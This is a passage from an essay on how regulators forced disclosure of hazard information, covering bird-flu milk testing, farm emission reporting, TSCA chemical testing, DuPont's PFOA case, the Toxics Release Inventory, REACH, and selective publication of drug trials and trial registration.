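In March 2024 the US Department of Agriculture confirmed the first known cases of H5N1 bird flu in dairy cows. Officials needed samples from farms to find out how far it had spread, but many farmers declined to provide them. Most infected cows recovered within a few weeks, so a farmer gained little from a diagnosis. A positive result could bring movement restrictions and trouble with milk buyers, and some farmers did not want officials talking to workers who lacked immigration papers. State officials also resisted. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, said publicly that federal health investigators needed to back off.

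The Food and Drug Administration could test milk from shops without a farmer's permission. In spring 2024 it tested 297 retail dairy products, made by processors in 38 states, and found fragments of the virus in about one in five. None contained live virus, which was good evidence that pasteurisation worked. At the time, the department had confirmed infected herds in only nine states. Processors mix milk from many farms, so the survey could not show what share of herds was infected, but it strongly suggested that farmers and vets were missing or not reporting cases.

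A federal order that took effect on 29 April 2024 required farmers to test milking cows before moving them to another state, although they had to test only 30 animals from larger groups. Laboratories and state vets had to report positive results. A farmer who kept the herd in one state could avoid testing.

On 6 December the department issued a broader order requiring dairy farms, milk hauliers and processing plants to provide samples of raw milk on request. Officials could begin with the storage silos at processing plants, where one sample contains milk from many farms. If a silo tested positive, they could then sample the farms that supplied it. A farmer who sold milk to a plant could no longer avoid the first round of testing by refusing to let anyone onto the farm.

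In January 2025, silo samples in Nevada led investigators to several infected herds. The cows carried a version of the virus that had been circulating in wild birds but that nobody had found in cattle before. Testing only cows about to cross state lines could easily have missed it.

### Air emissions from animal farms

Manure from large livestock farms gives off ammonia and hydrogen sulfide. Both gases irritate the lungs, and hydrogen sulfide can kill. Two US laws require reports of releases above 100 pounds a day of either gas. A 1980 law covers reports to the federal government, and a 1986 law covers reports to state and local officials.

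In December 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted all farms from reporting gases from animal waste to federal authorities, and all but the largest farms from reporting them to state and local authorities. It reasoned that officials were unlikely to send an emergency team in response to such a report. Environmental groups sued, and in April 2017 the D.C. Circuit struck down the exemption. The court pointed to evidence that stirring a manure pit can release enough gas to make people seriously ill or kill them, and that local officials could use the reports when neighbours complained of a smell.

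The farm lobby then went to Congress. In March 2018, before the court's decision took practical effect, Congress put a permanent exemption from the federal reports into a large spending bill. The EPA extended it to state and local reports in 2019.

Farm groups said the reports would overwhelm emergency services with information about routine emissions. This is a reasonable objection to treating every farm as an emergency, but the 1980 law already had a simpler procedure for continuous releases, which requires an initial notice and occasional updates instead of daily calls. Farm groups also feared that activists would use published reports to harass families living on their farms. Congress could have addressed that concern by restricting access to addresses instead of abolishing the reports.

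Their best argument was that farmers had no reliable way to estimate their emissions. Emissions vary with the weather, the feed and the design of the barn, and few farms have instruments to measure them. But a 2005 deal between the EPA and the industry was supposed to solve this problem. The EPA agreed not to pursue thousands of livestock operations for past violations of air pollution and reporting laws, and the operations paid for a study of emissions at about two dozen sites. The EPA was to turn the results into methods any farm could use to estimate its emissions, and the operations would stay protected until it did. In 2017 the agency's inspector general found that, eleven years after the agreement, the EPA had not finished any of the methods.

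## Industrial chemicals: demanding proof of harm before a test can be ordered

Creekstone needed the government's permission to test its cattle. American chemical companies have always been free to test their products, but for forty years the government found it very hard to make them do so.

### The testing rule in the 1976 Act

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers most industrial chemicals but not pesticides, food or drugs. Its stated policy was that the companies making and processing chemicals should be responsible for developing data on their effects, but it did not directly require any tests. EPA had to issue a rule specifying which chemicals to test and how. Section 4 of the Act set out what EPA had to establish before issuing such a rule.

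The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described what EPA had to find before it could order a test in *Chemical Regulation* (2005). EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and a substantial amount reached, or might reach, people or the environment.

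The danger finding is circular, because evidence that a chemical may be dangerous usually comes from the kind of test EPA wants to order. *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997), a report for the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), calls this a Catch-22. EPA also had to make the case separately for each test on each chemical.

EPA could order some tests without first proving harm. The law required only that a chemical "may present" a risk, a weaker standard than "presents", and in 1988 the D.C. Circuit upheld a test rule because EPA needed only a more than theoretical reason to suspect one. EPA could also order tests based on exposure, with no evidence of harm. But it had to estimate how many people came into contact with the chemical, by what route, how much and for how long, and it rarely had measurements. In 1990 another appeals court told EPA to explain what "substantial"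 meant in the exposure provision. Three years later EPA published its thresholds, which included production of a million pounds a year and exposure of 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the public.

GAO (1980) found that nobody had yet tested a single chemical under the Act. GAO later found that the first 16 chemicals to complete the process took an average of eight years from nomination for testing to the end of EPA's review. By 2005 EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979, and a single rule could take two to ten years.

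EPA tried to avoid writing rules by negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies, but a federal court ruled in 1984 that these were not a lawful substitute. From 1986 EPA used agreements that it considered legally enforceable. Testing under these usually began within a year, but companies could decline to sign, and the agreements covered only about 60 chemicals by 2005.

Companies had to notify EPA of a new chemical 90 days before starting production. Most had not tested it, so EPA estimated its toxicity by comparing it with similar molecules. When EPA asked for test data, companies often abandoned the chemical because they doubted that sales would repay the cost of testing.

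### The industry's case for the rule

The chemical industry had a reasonable argument for making EPA justify each test. Thousands of industrial chemicals hardly reach anyone, and testing them all would take money and laboratory animals that might be better used on the most worrying chemicals. Congress had also told EPA to avoid unnecessary barriers to innovation.

Companies also argued that EPA could learn a lot without new tests. Dow told EDF that toxicologists could judge one of Dow's untested chemicals from well-studied chemicals with a similar structure. Industry representatives told GAO that EPA already had the power to demand any studies and exposure data companies held, and could then decide whether it needed more. EPA officials replied that this would mean writing two rules instead of one, and that even the first could take years. In 1996 the industry still maintained that the Act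 had "no fundamental flaws".

The need to set priorities is a good argument against giving every chemical an expensive cancer study, but a much weaker one against cheap screening tests, because regulators need the screening results to set sensible priorities.

### Counting the untested chemicals

Roe and colleagues measured how much the public could find out about the most heavily used chemicals. They randomly sampled 100 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year and that regulators had already singled out for attention. They searched for published studies in six categories of health test, including repeated doses, genetic damage and harm to reproduction. The United States and other industrial countries had agreed in 1990 that these six were the minimum needed for a first judgement.

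For 71 of the 100 chemicals, the published studies did not meet that minimum. More than 90% had some test of short-term poisoning, usually one that checked whether a dose killed the animal, but more than half had no test of long-term exposure. Only five of the 71 had ever been subject to a test requirement under the 1976 Act.

EDF rounded its result up to "nearly 75%" in the report's summary. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily have been between the low sixties and about 80%, so the study could not show whether testing had improved since 1984, when the National Research Council's figure was 78%. The study counted only public studies, which would make companies look more ignorant than they were, but chemicals that already worried regulators were probably better tested than the rest. EDF asked Dow and DuPont to check the scores for 17 of their chemicals, and they agreed with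 15. Dow had private studies of one of the others, and DuPont pointed to a published study that EDF had missed.

In 1998 EPA did its own count of all 2,863 high-volume chemicals rather than a sample. It looked for public data on six basic questions about toxicity and what happens to a chemical in the environment. Only 7% of the chemicals had data on all six, and 43% had none. EPA's result was worse than EDF's partly because EPA looked for environmental data as well as health data. A study by the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, also confirmed the finding, according to EDF's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*.

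### The voluntary testing programme

EDF had meanwhile asked the chief executives of the 100 largest American chemical manufacturers to screen their high-volume chemicals by 2000. In December 1997 it bought newspaper advertisements, headed "Santa Isn't The Only One Making Two Lists", that named eleven companies that had agreed and six that had declined (Environmental Defense Fund, *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse*, 1997).

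PBS reported that the trade association first offered to raise testing to 100 chemicals a year by 2003. At that pace the job would have taken nearly thirty years. In October 1998 EPA, EDF and two industry associations announced a much faster programme, the High Production Volume Challenge. Companies would volunteer to "sponsor" about 2,800 chemicals and publish basic data on each by 2004. Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects* reports an industry cost estimate of $500 million to $700 million, or about $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical.

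Sponsors could use existing studies or computer predictions instead of new tests. By 2005 companies had agreed to cover more than ten times as many chemicals as EPA had reached with test rules since 1976, leaving about 300 without a sponsor. But Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks* found the programme still well short of its promises more than a year and a half after the deadline. EPA had to go back to writing rules for the unsponsored chemicals. Its first such rule, in 2006, covered 17 chemicals.

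The programme is good evidence that publicity can get companies to test, particularly when an outsider has counted the gaps and can name the companies responsible. It is weaker evidence for relying on voluntary testing, because the companies least willing to test could stay out.

### The 1991 amnesty for late reports

The 1976 Act also required companies to report substantial risks, a duty EPA still enforces. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces this duty to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers such as that of vinyl chloride, a plastics ingredient that caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

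By 1991 EPA had found that some companies were not reporting alarming results in animals because, after weighing other evidence, they had decided that the results did not matter. EPA held that companies should consider reporting findings such as tumours and birth defects at once, without first doing a full risk assessment. Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that the penalties were high enough to discourage them from looking through their old studies.

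EPA denied that it had changed its interpretation, but it reduced the penalties. Under its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that searched its files and submitted what it should have reported would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other. The total was capped at $1 million per company, so a company with 500 unreported animal studies would pay an average of $2,000 for each. The ordinary maximum was $25,000 for every day a report was late. The original terms required companies to agree that each late study was a violation, but EPA soon changed the terms so that companies neither admitted nor denied it.

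Wagner recounts that companies handed over 11,000 studies under the amnesty, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. EPA had settled with 123 companies by 1996. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* lists a total of 25,222 initial notices from 1977 to December 2025, including those from the amnesty. If each study counted as one notice, the amnesty produced more than 40% of that total.

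The response shows how poorly companies had complied, although some of the studies may have been borderline cases that they submitted to be safe. It also supports their complaint that high penalties had deterred them from checking. But an amnesty can reward companies for waiting, and it works only if they expect stricter enforcement afterwards. In the same notice, EPA promised to pursue companies that did not take part.

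Many of the reports that EPA received also went unreviewed for a time. EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting staff review, and that 920 of these were of high interest to other parts of the agency.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont took part in the amnesty and signed its settlement in October 1996, but it did not hand over some of its most important results.

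From 1951 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. By 1987 it understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own community limit of one part per billion, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. In 1997 EPA asked for all known information on PFOA's toxicity under the plant's waste permit, and DuPont left the 1981 blood results out of its reply.

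EPA learned of these findings from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill. Bilott obtained the company's internal documents through the farmer's lawsuit and sent copies to EPA in March 2001. Later that year he brought a class action for people whose water contained PFOA.

EPA filed its first complaint in 2004. According to EPA's memorandum justifying the eventual settlement, DuPont had withheld the placenta results for 7,204 days, which came to $183.8 million at the maximum daily rate. EPA could charge that rate only if it proved that the withholding had directly disrupted its work on serious risks. Otherwise, its penalty policy reduced the figure to $6.1 million. If a judge decided that penalties could go back only five years, the maximum would be $16.6 million. DuPont was also ready to argue that it had already submitted similar animal data,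 so the human results only confirmed what EPA knew.

The amnesty made the drinking water charge even harder to prove. EPA had amended the amnesty's terms repeatedly between 1991 and 1996, and DuPont claimed that one amendment waived enforcement for all reports of environmental contamination. The judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. EPA thought it might recover nothing on that charge.

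In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on research and school science projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any environmental statute. DuPont earned about $2 billion that year, so the penalty was roughly two days' profit. The company admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). The case may still have deterred others, since EPA noted a significant increase in risk notices from industry after the agency filed the first complaint.

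The class action produced much more information than the penalty did. DuPont agreed to pay for a health study and, if the results justified it, for medical monitoring that could cost up to $235 million. In 2005 and 2006 about 69,000 people gave blood and answered questions about their health. Three epidemiologists accepted by both sides then spent years analysing the data and running further studies. By 2012 they had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. They found no probable link to many other conditions, including birth defects.

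Under the settlement, DuPont could not dispute that PFOA could cause the six linked conditions, and residents gave up claims over the other conditions. Residents therefore did not have to prove that PFOA could cause those six, a burden that usually protects a company whose product nobody has studied. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over its Teflon business, paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

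The residents had a strong case largely because DuPont had tested its workers and the residents' water and kept the results. Their success therefore doesn't show that lawsuits can replace a duty to test.

### Bhopal and the Toxics Release Inventory

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods. Indian officials counted more than 3,700 deaths, and other estimates are much higher. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Wagner notes that the plant had advance notice of the leak but waited more than an hour after the gas escaped to warn its neighbours.

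Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of a different chemical there sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it hard to argue that such accidents happened only abroad. Congress responded in 1986 by passing the emergency planning law that also required farms to report their gases to local officials.

Besides requiring emergency plans, the law created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturers above a certain size had to report each year how much of some 300 listed chemicals they released into air, water and land, and EPA had to put the figures in a public database. Companies could use estimates, and the law expressly did not require them to install monitors.

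The first figures appeared in 1989. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Shortly before publication, Monsanto's chief executive had promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. Across all manufacturers, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and the mid-1990s.

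Some of that fall appeared in the reported figures but not in actual releases. Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller found in 1998 that several large reductions came from changes in how plants classified or estimated their waste. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold, after which their remaining releases were no longer counted. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the inventory with EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match the monitor readings. Wagner cites a related case in which researchers flew over Texas plants and found far more hydrocarbons than would be expected from the plants' permits and emissions inventories.

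It is also hard to separate the effect of publication from other causes, because the duty began nationwide all at once and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The share price studies are fairly good evidence that publication embarrassed companies into acting, but they don't show how much of the total decline publication caused.

The reported amounts were also hard to interpret. Of the 47 chemicals in EDF's sample that appeared in the inventory, 51% lacked the minimum set of health tests.

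### REACH: no data, no market

European law had required tests of new chemicals since the early 1980s but exempted those already on sale. This gave companies a reason to keep using older chemicals that nobody had tested. In 2003 the European Commission proposed REACH, a single system for new and existing chemicals that would require companies to produce the data themselves.

European manufacturers warned of lost jobs, and the Bush administration joined American companies in lobbying against the plan. The Commission estimated the total cost at €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion. Before adopting the law in December 2006, European legislators reduced the data required for many chemicals made in small quantities.

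One article of the regulation is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information about its hazards. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies that sell the same chemical normally register it together and share the cost of tests. Companies had to register older chemicals in stages between 2010 and 2018, starting mainly with those made in the largest quantities.

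An untested chemical stayed on sale in the United States while EPA tried to justify a test. Under REACH, delay hurts the manufacturer, because it cannot legally sell an unregistered chemical. Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the 2018 deadline.

German government scientists concluded in 2018 that about a third of the files they checked on high-volume chemicals did not meet the data requirements. Companies can often use data on similar chemicals instead of running new tests, which reduces animal testing but can let them overstate how similar the chemicals are. The agency initially had to check only 5% of registrations in detail, and the EU raised this minimum to 20% after such criticism.

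### The bargain of 2016

REACH also weakened the American industry's case against testing, because many American companies had to produce data for Europe anyway. In 2005, before REACH passed, industry representatives had told GAO that they would not object to giving EPA the same information.

Meanwhile, American states were writing their own rules. In 2008 California, Maine and Washington passed laws on hazardous chemicals in consumer products, and several states later banned the plastics ingredient bisphenol A from baby bottles. Companies that sold nationwide faced lists and deadlines that differed from state to state, and AI developers now make a similar complaint about state AI laws. In 2009 GAO added EPA's control of toxic chemicals to its list of high-risk government programmes. That August the industry's main association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, published principles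 for modernising an Act it had defended thirteen years earlier.

Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey had been proposing stricter bills since 2005, but none passed. In 2013 he agreed on a compromise with David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, a state with a large chemical industry. Lautenberg died weeks later. After three more years of negotiation, mostly over how far federal law should override state laws, the House passed the reform by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it in June 2016.

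EPA can now order a company to test a chemical without first finding that it may be dangerous or that many people are exposed to it. EPA must explain why it needs the information, for example to complete a risk evaluation or review a new chemical. It can send the order directly to the company, which avoids years of rulemaking. But Congress did not adopt the European principle. When EPA orders tests to help it set priorities, the Act forbids it to impose a minimum set of data on chemicals in general, so EPA must still decide when to require testing.

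For several years, EPA ordered hardly any tests. Toxic-Free Future's *EPA is shirking its responsibility to require chemical safety testing* criticized the agency for beginning to evaluate a pigment called PV29 in 2016 without ordering health studies, and then lacking the data to say whether it was safe. EPA sent its first large group of test orders in January 2021, for nine chemicals under evaluation. It later ordered tests on some PFAS, the chemical family that includes PFOA, but has since moved to narrow a separate requirement that companies report on them.

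In return for accepting stronger federal powers, the industry obtained broader preemption of state rules. Once EPA decides that a chemical is safe for a particular use, or restricts that use, states generally cannot impose different restrictions to address the same risk. They also generally cannot introduce new restrictions while EPA is evaluating a high-priority chemical, which can take three years or more. Several state attorneys general objected that this pause would leave people unprotected while EPA deliberated. As a partial concession, Congress preserved restrictions that states had adopted before 22 April 2016 and let states apply for waivers.

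The preemption is narrower for measurement than for bans. A state cannot demand tests that would probably duplicate information EPA has already required. But the state can make companies monitor their chemicals or disclose where they use them, even after EPA has declared those uses safe.

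## Medicines: testing, but publishing only favourable results

American law still leaves EPA to decide when a chemical company must run a test, but drug companies have had to test new medicines for safety since 1938 and to show that they work since 1962. Congress passed both laws after disasters. Neither law required companies to publish their results, so for decades doctors read a selection of trials that made many drugs look better than they were.

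### The Elixir and the 1938 Act

Under the food and drugs law of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without testing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only after finding a violation, such as a false label. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration proposed a replacement law, which would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, made companies disclose ingredients and given officials power over false advertising. It did not require tests before sale. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, recalls in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the drafters kept to the FDA's existing role of policing the market. He thought Congress would never have accepted a licensing system.

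Even so, the bill had many opponents. Makers of over-the-counter remedies said it would take away Americans' right to treat themselves. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue, and most newspapers barely mentioned the bill. Apple growers fought limits on the lead and arsenic that their sprays left on fruit. The Federal Trade Commission, which already regulated advertising, lobbied to keep that job. The Senate passed versions of the bill in 1935 and 1937 and the House passed one in 1936, but the two chambers never agreed on a text.

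In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. The company's owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," but a few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

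FDA inspectors recovered almost all of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir" rather than a "solution", because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The inspectors had no other legal grounds to seize it.

Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the pending bills, which would only have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug afterwards. Congress therefore added a section on new drugs. A company had to send reports of its safety tests to the government, and officials could block the drug if the tests were inadequate. If officials did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling it. The Senate approved a version of this section without debate, while the apple growers kept fighting over their own clause until the final weeks.

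Roosevelt signed the Act in June 1938. Cavers had seldom doubted that some law would pass, so the disaster probably mattered more for adding a duty to test, which the bill had lacked, than for speeding its passage.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the price of medicines. John Swann, the FDA's historian, recounts in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that a former drug executive surprised people by saying that some products didn't work. The 1938 Act had not explicitly required medicines to work.

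Kefauver introduced a bill in April 1961 that would have required companies to show that new drugs were effective and given the FDA more control over how they tested drugs on patients. To lower prices, it would also have forced companies to license their patents to competitors. The industry opposed the bill, as did the American Medical Association and many medical researchers, who did not want the FDA to supervise their trials. Opponents of compulsory licensing also argued that companies would take fewer risks on research if they had to share the results.

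The Kennedy administration had other priorities. Wilbur Cohen, who managed its health legislation, recalled that the bill's patent provisions were at one stage "problem number 37" (National Library of Medicine, *Wilbur J. Cohen*, 1974). The Senate Judiciary Committee removed compulsory licensing before sending the bill to the full Senate in July 1962.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research and sent the application back. Merrell complained to her superiors, who supported her. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Swann puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects.

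The 1938 Act kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but it let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research. Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. About ten American babies were born with limb defects as a result.

American newspapers paid little attention until Kefauver's staff leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, which put Kelsey on its front page on 15 July 1962. In August President Kennedy sent the committee seven amendments to strengthen the bill. The Congressional Record (1962) shows that the committee then rewrote the sections on factory inspection, drug approval and effectiveness, but left the patent section unchanged. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it in October.

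Under the new law, a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had failed to object in time. It had to test the drug on animals before giving it to people, and doctors running trials generally had to get their patients' consent. The company also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, which in practice came to mean controlled trials.

Thalidomide was an odd argument for that last requirement, since it seems to have worked well as a sedative, but the disaster helped to pass it because Kefauver already had a bill waiting. It did not save the parts of the bill he cared about most. Time's *New Drug Law* predicted that the law would not lower prices and would change little for the leading companies, whose standards were already high, but would put some borderline manufacturers out of business. The leading companies therefore had much less to lose from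 compulsory testing than from compulsory licensing.

### What the FDA saw and doctors did not

A company seeking approval had to tell the FDA about every trial it meant to rely on, set out in advance how it would analyse the results, and then report them. The FDA usually wanted two successful trials, and a company could run more than two to get them. The company could then choose which trials to send to a medical journal, and doctors had no way of knowing if it had left any out.

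Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, worked out how much difference this made. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008), he and his colleagues obtained the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched the journals for each trial's results and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer whether it had published them.

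| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to favour the drug. The FDA judged that only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) did so.

The 11 trials in the fourth column failed on the main measure the company had chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. An antidepressant trial might record scores on several depression scales at several times, and one of these can easily look good by chance, so it matters that the company names its main measure before seeing the data.

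Turner and colleagues also calculated an effect size for each trial, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was between 11% and 69% higher. The drugs still beat the placebo on average when the researchers included every trial, so the published results overstated a real benefit.

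The comparison does not show whether companies did not submit the failed trials or journals rejected them as dull. But a journal's lack of interest would not easily explain why an article about a failed trial omitted its main result. The problem also extended beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of the literature, found examples involving about 50 treatments for 40 conditions.

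The FDA had all of this information and used it to decide which drugs to approve, but it did little to correct the journals. Even researchers who requested its data did not always get all of it. When Irving Kirsch and colleagues requested data on six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the FDA's documents lacked the average change in patients' scores for nine trials. In all nine, the drug had not done significantly better than the placebo. Kirsch's team found four of the missing results on a public website that the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had set up because of a lawsuit.

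### Paroxetine and the call for a register

Researchers had been calling for an international register of all trials since at least 1986. That year, the Australian cancer specialist John Simes compared published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with trials that researchers had registered before knowing the results. The published trials suggested that combining several drugs helped patients live longer, but the registered trials showed no clear difference. Simes wanted a register of all trials so that anyone could see which ones had never been published.

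In 1997 Congress ordered the government to set up a public register of trials for serious and life-threatening diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The law did not require anyone to report results, and it set no penalty for leaving a trial out. In 2002 the FDA checked cancer trials and found that companies had registered only about half of those they should have.

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. The FDA had approved the drug only for adults, but doctors could legally prescribe it to anyone, and in 2002 they wrote about two million prescriptions for children and teenagers. According to the complaint, the company had run at least five trials in young people and published only one. The others had failed to show that the drug worked in depressed children, and some suggested a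 higher risk of suicidal behaviour. An internal memo from 1998 recommended managing the release of the data to limit any commercial damage.

GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing and said it had given all the studies to regulators. This was probably a good defence under federal drug law, which did not require publication. Spitzer avoided this problem by suing under New York's law against business fraud, arguing that a company misleads doctors when it uses good results to promote a drug and conceals bad ones. GlaxoSmithKline settled in August for $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a company its size, and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

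### The journals' refusal

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients from July 2005, and researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. They had to use a register that was free to search, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and run by a non-profit body.

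Three weeks after the announcement, the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because a trial had shown that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it. Evidence of the danger to the heart had existed for years. In 2000 the *New England Journal* had published a large trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on an older painkiller, but Merck argued that this was because the older drug protected the heart. The article left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Merck said that these had happened after the trial's cut-off date, but the journal's editors later said that at least two of the authors had known about them well before publication.

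Vioxx therefore could not have prompted the journals' rule, but it made the rule harder to resist. It was also a poor example of the problem registration solves, because Merck had published the trial and the FDA knew about the extra heart attacks.

Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, found that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. Much of this was a rush to register old trials before the deadline, but new registrations also rose from 30 a week before the rule and settled at about 220. US law on registration did not change during those months, so the journals' rule almost certainly caused most of the increase.

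Journals had this power because companies needed them. An article in a leading journal is among the most persuasive advertisements a drug can have, and Merck bought about 900,000 reprints of the 2000 Vioxx article to give to doctors. Academic researchers, who enrol many of the patients, also need publications for their careers. A single journal that refused unregistered trials would have lost good papers to its rivals, but if all the leading journals refused them, companies would have had nowhere comparable to publish.

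It mattered just as much that the journals required registration before a trial began. Suppose a company is about to start six trials of a drug and expects two to go well. It doesn't know which two, so it has to register all six to be sure it can publish the successes. If it then publishes only those two, anyone who checks the register can see that four trials are missing. If the journals had allowed registration after the results came in, the company could have registered only the two successes.

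Registration also cost very little, and the editors did not need a legislature's approval. Their rule covered trials in countries such as Poland and India as well as those in the United States.

But the journals could not make anyone publish a result. A company that registered a trial and then withheld the results lost only the chance to publish them, which it did not want to do. Editors also could not inspect a company's files or force the release of results from trials that had finished years earlier on drugs still in use.

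Journal editors did not always enforce their own registration rule. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials published in 2008 and found that fewer than half were adequately registered, meaning that the register listed a clear main measure before the trial ended. In nearly a third of those, the main measure in the article differed from the one in the register. Any editor could have noticed this by comparing the two, but editors had some reason not to check closely, since journals compete for important trials and earn money from reprints.

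### Trade secrets and misread data

Companies said registration would help their competitors. In 2005 the World Health Organization listed 20 facts that every entry should contain, and the industry wanted to delay disclosing five of them: the trial's scientific title, the name of the drug, the number of patients, the main measure and the most important secondary measures. A rival could learn from these which diseases a company was working on and how it hoped to prove its drug worked.

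This was a legitimate concern, particularly for small companies with one promising product. But companies have to describe a trial to hundreds of doctors and patients to recruit them, so competitors often know about it already. Hiding the main measure would also have defeated much of the purpose, because nobody could have checked whether the company had switched it. The WHO and the journals insisted on all 20 items. Some companies had at first entered phrases such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, but Zarin and colleagues found that such entries fell from 10% of industry trials to 2% between May and October 2005.

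Companies had a stronger objection to publishing results. They feared that patients would see an alarming number and stop taking a useful medicine, or that critics would search the tables until they found a difference that had arisen by chance. The industry's trade association opened a website for results in 2004, but companies did not have to use it.

In May 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia, many of them unpublished, and reported that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Much of their data came from the website the company had created after the paroxetine settlement. Sales fell sharply, and the FDA later restricted the drug. But a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the increase, and in 2013 the agency lifted most of the restrictions. The company's critics could not have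 raised the question without the data, but the answer was less certain than the headlines had suggested.

### The 2007 statute

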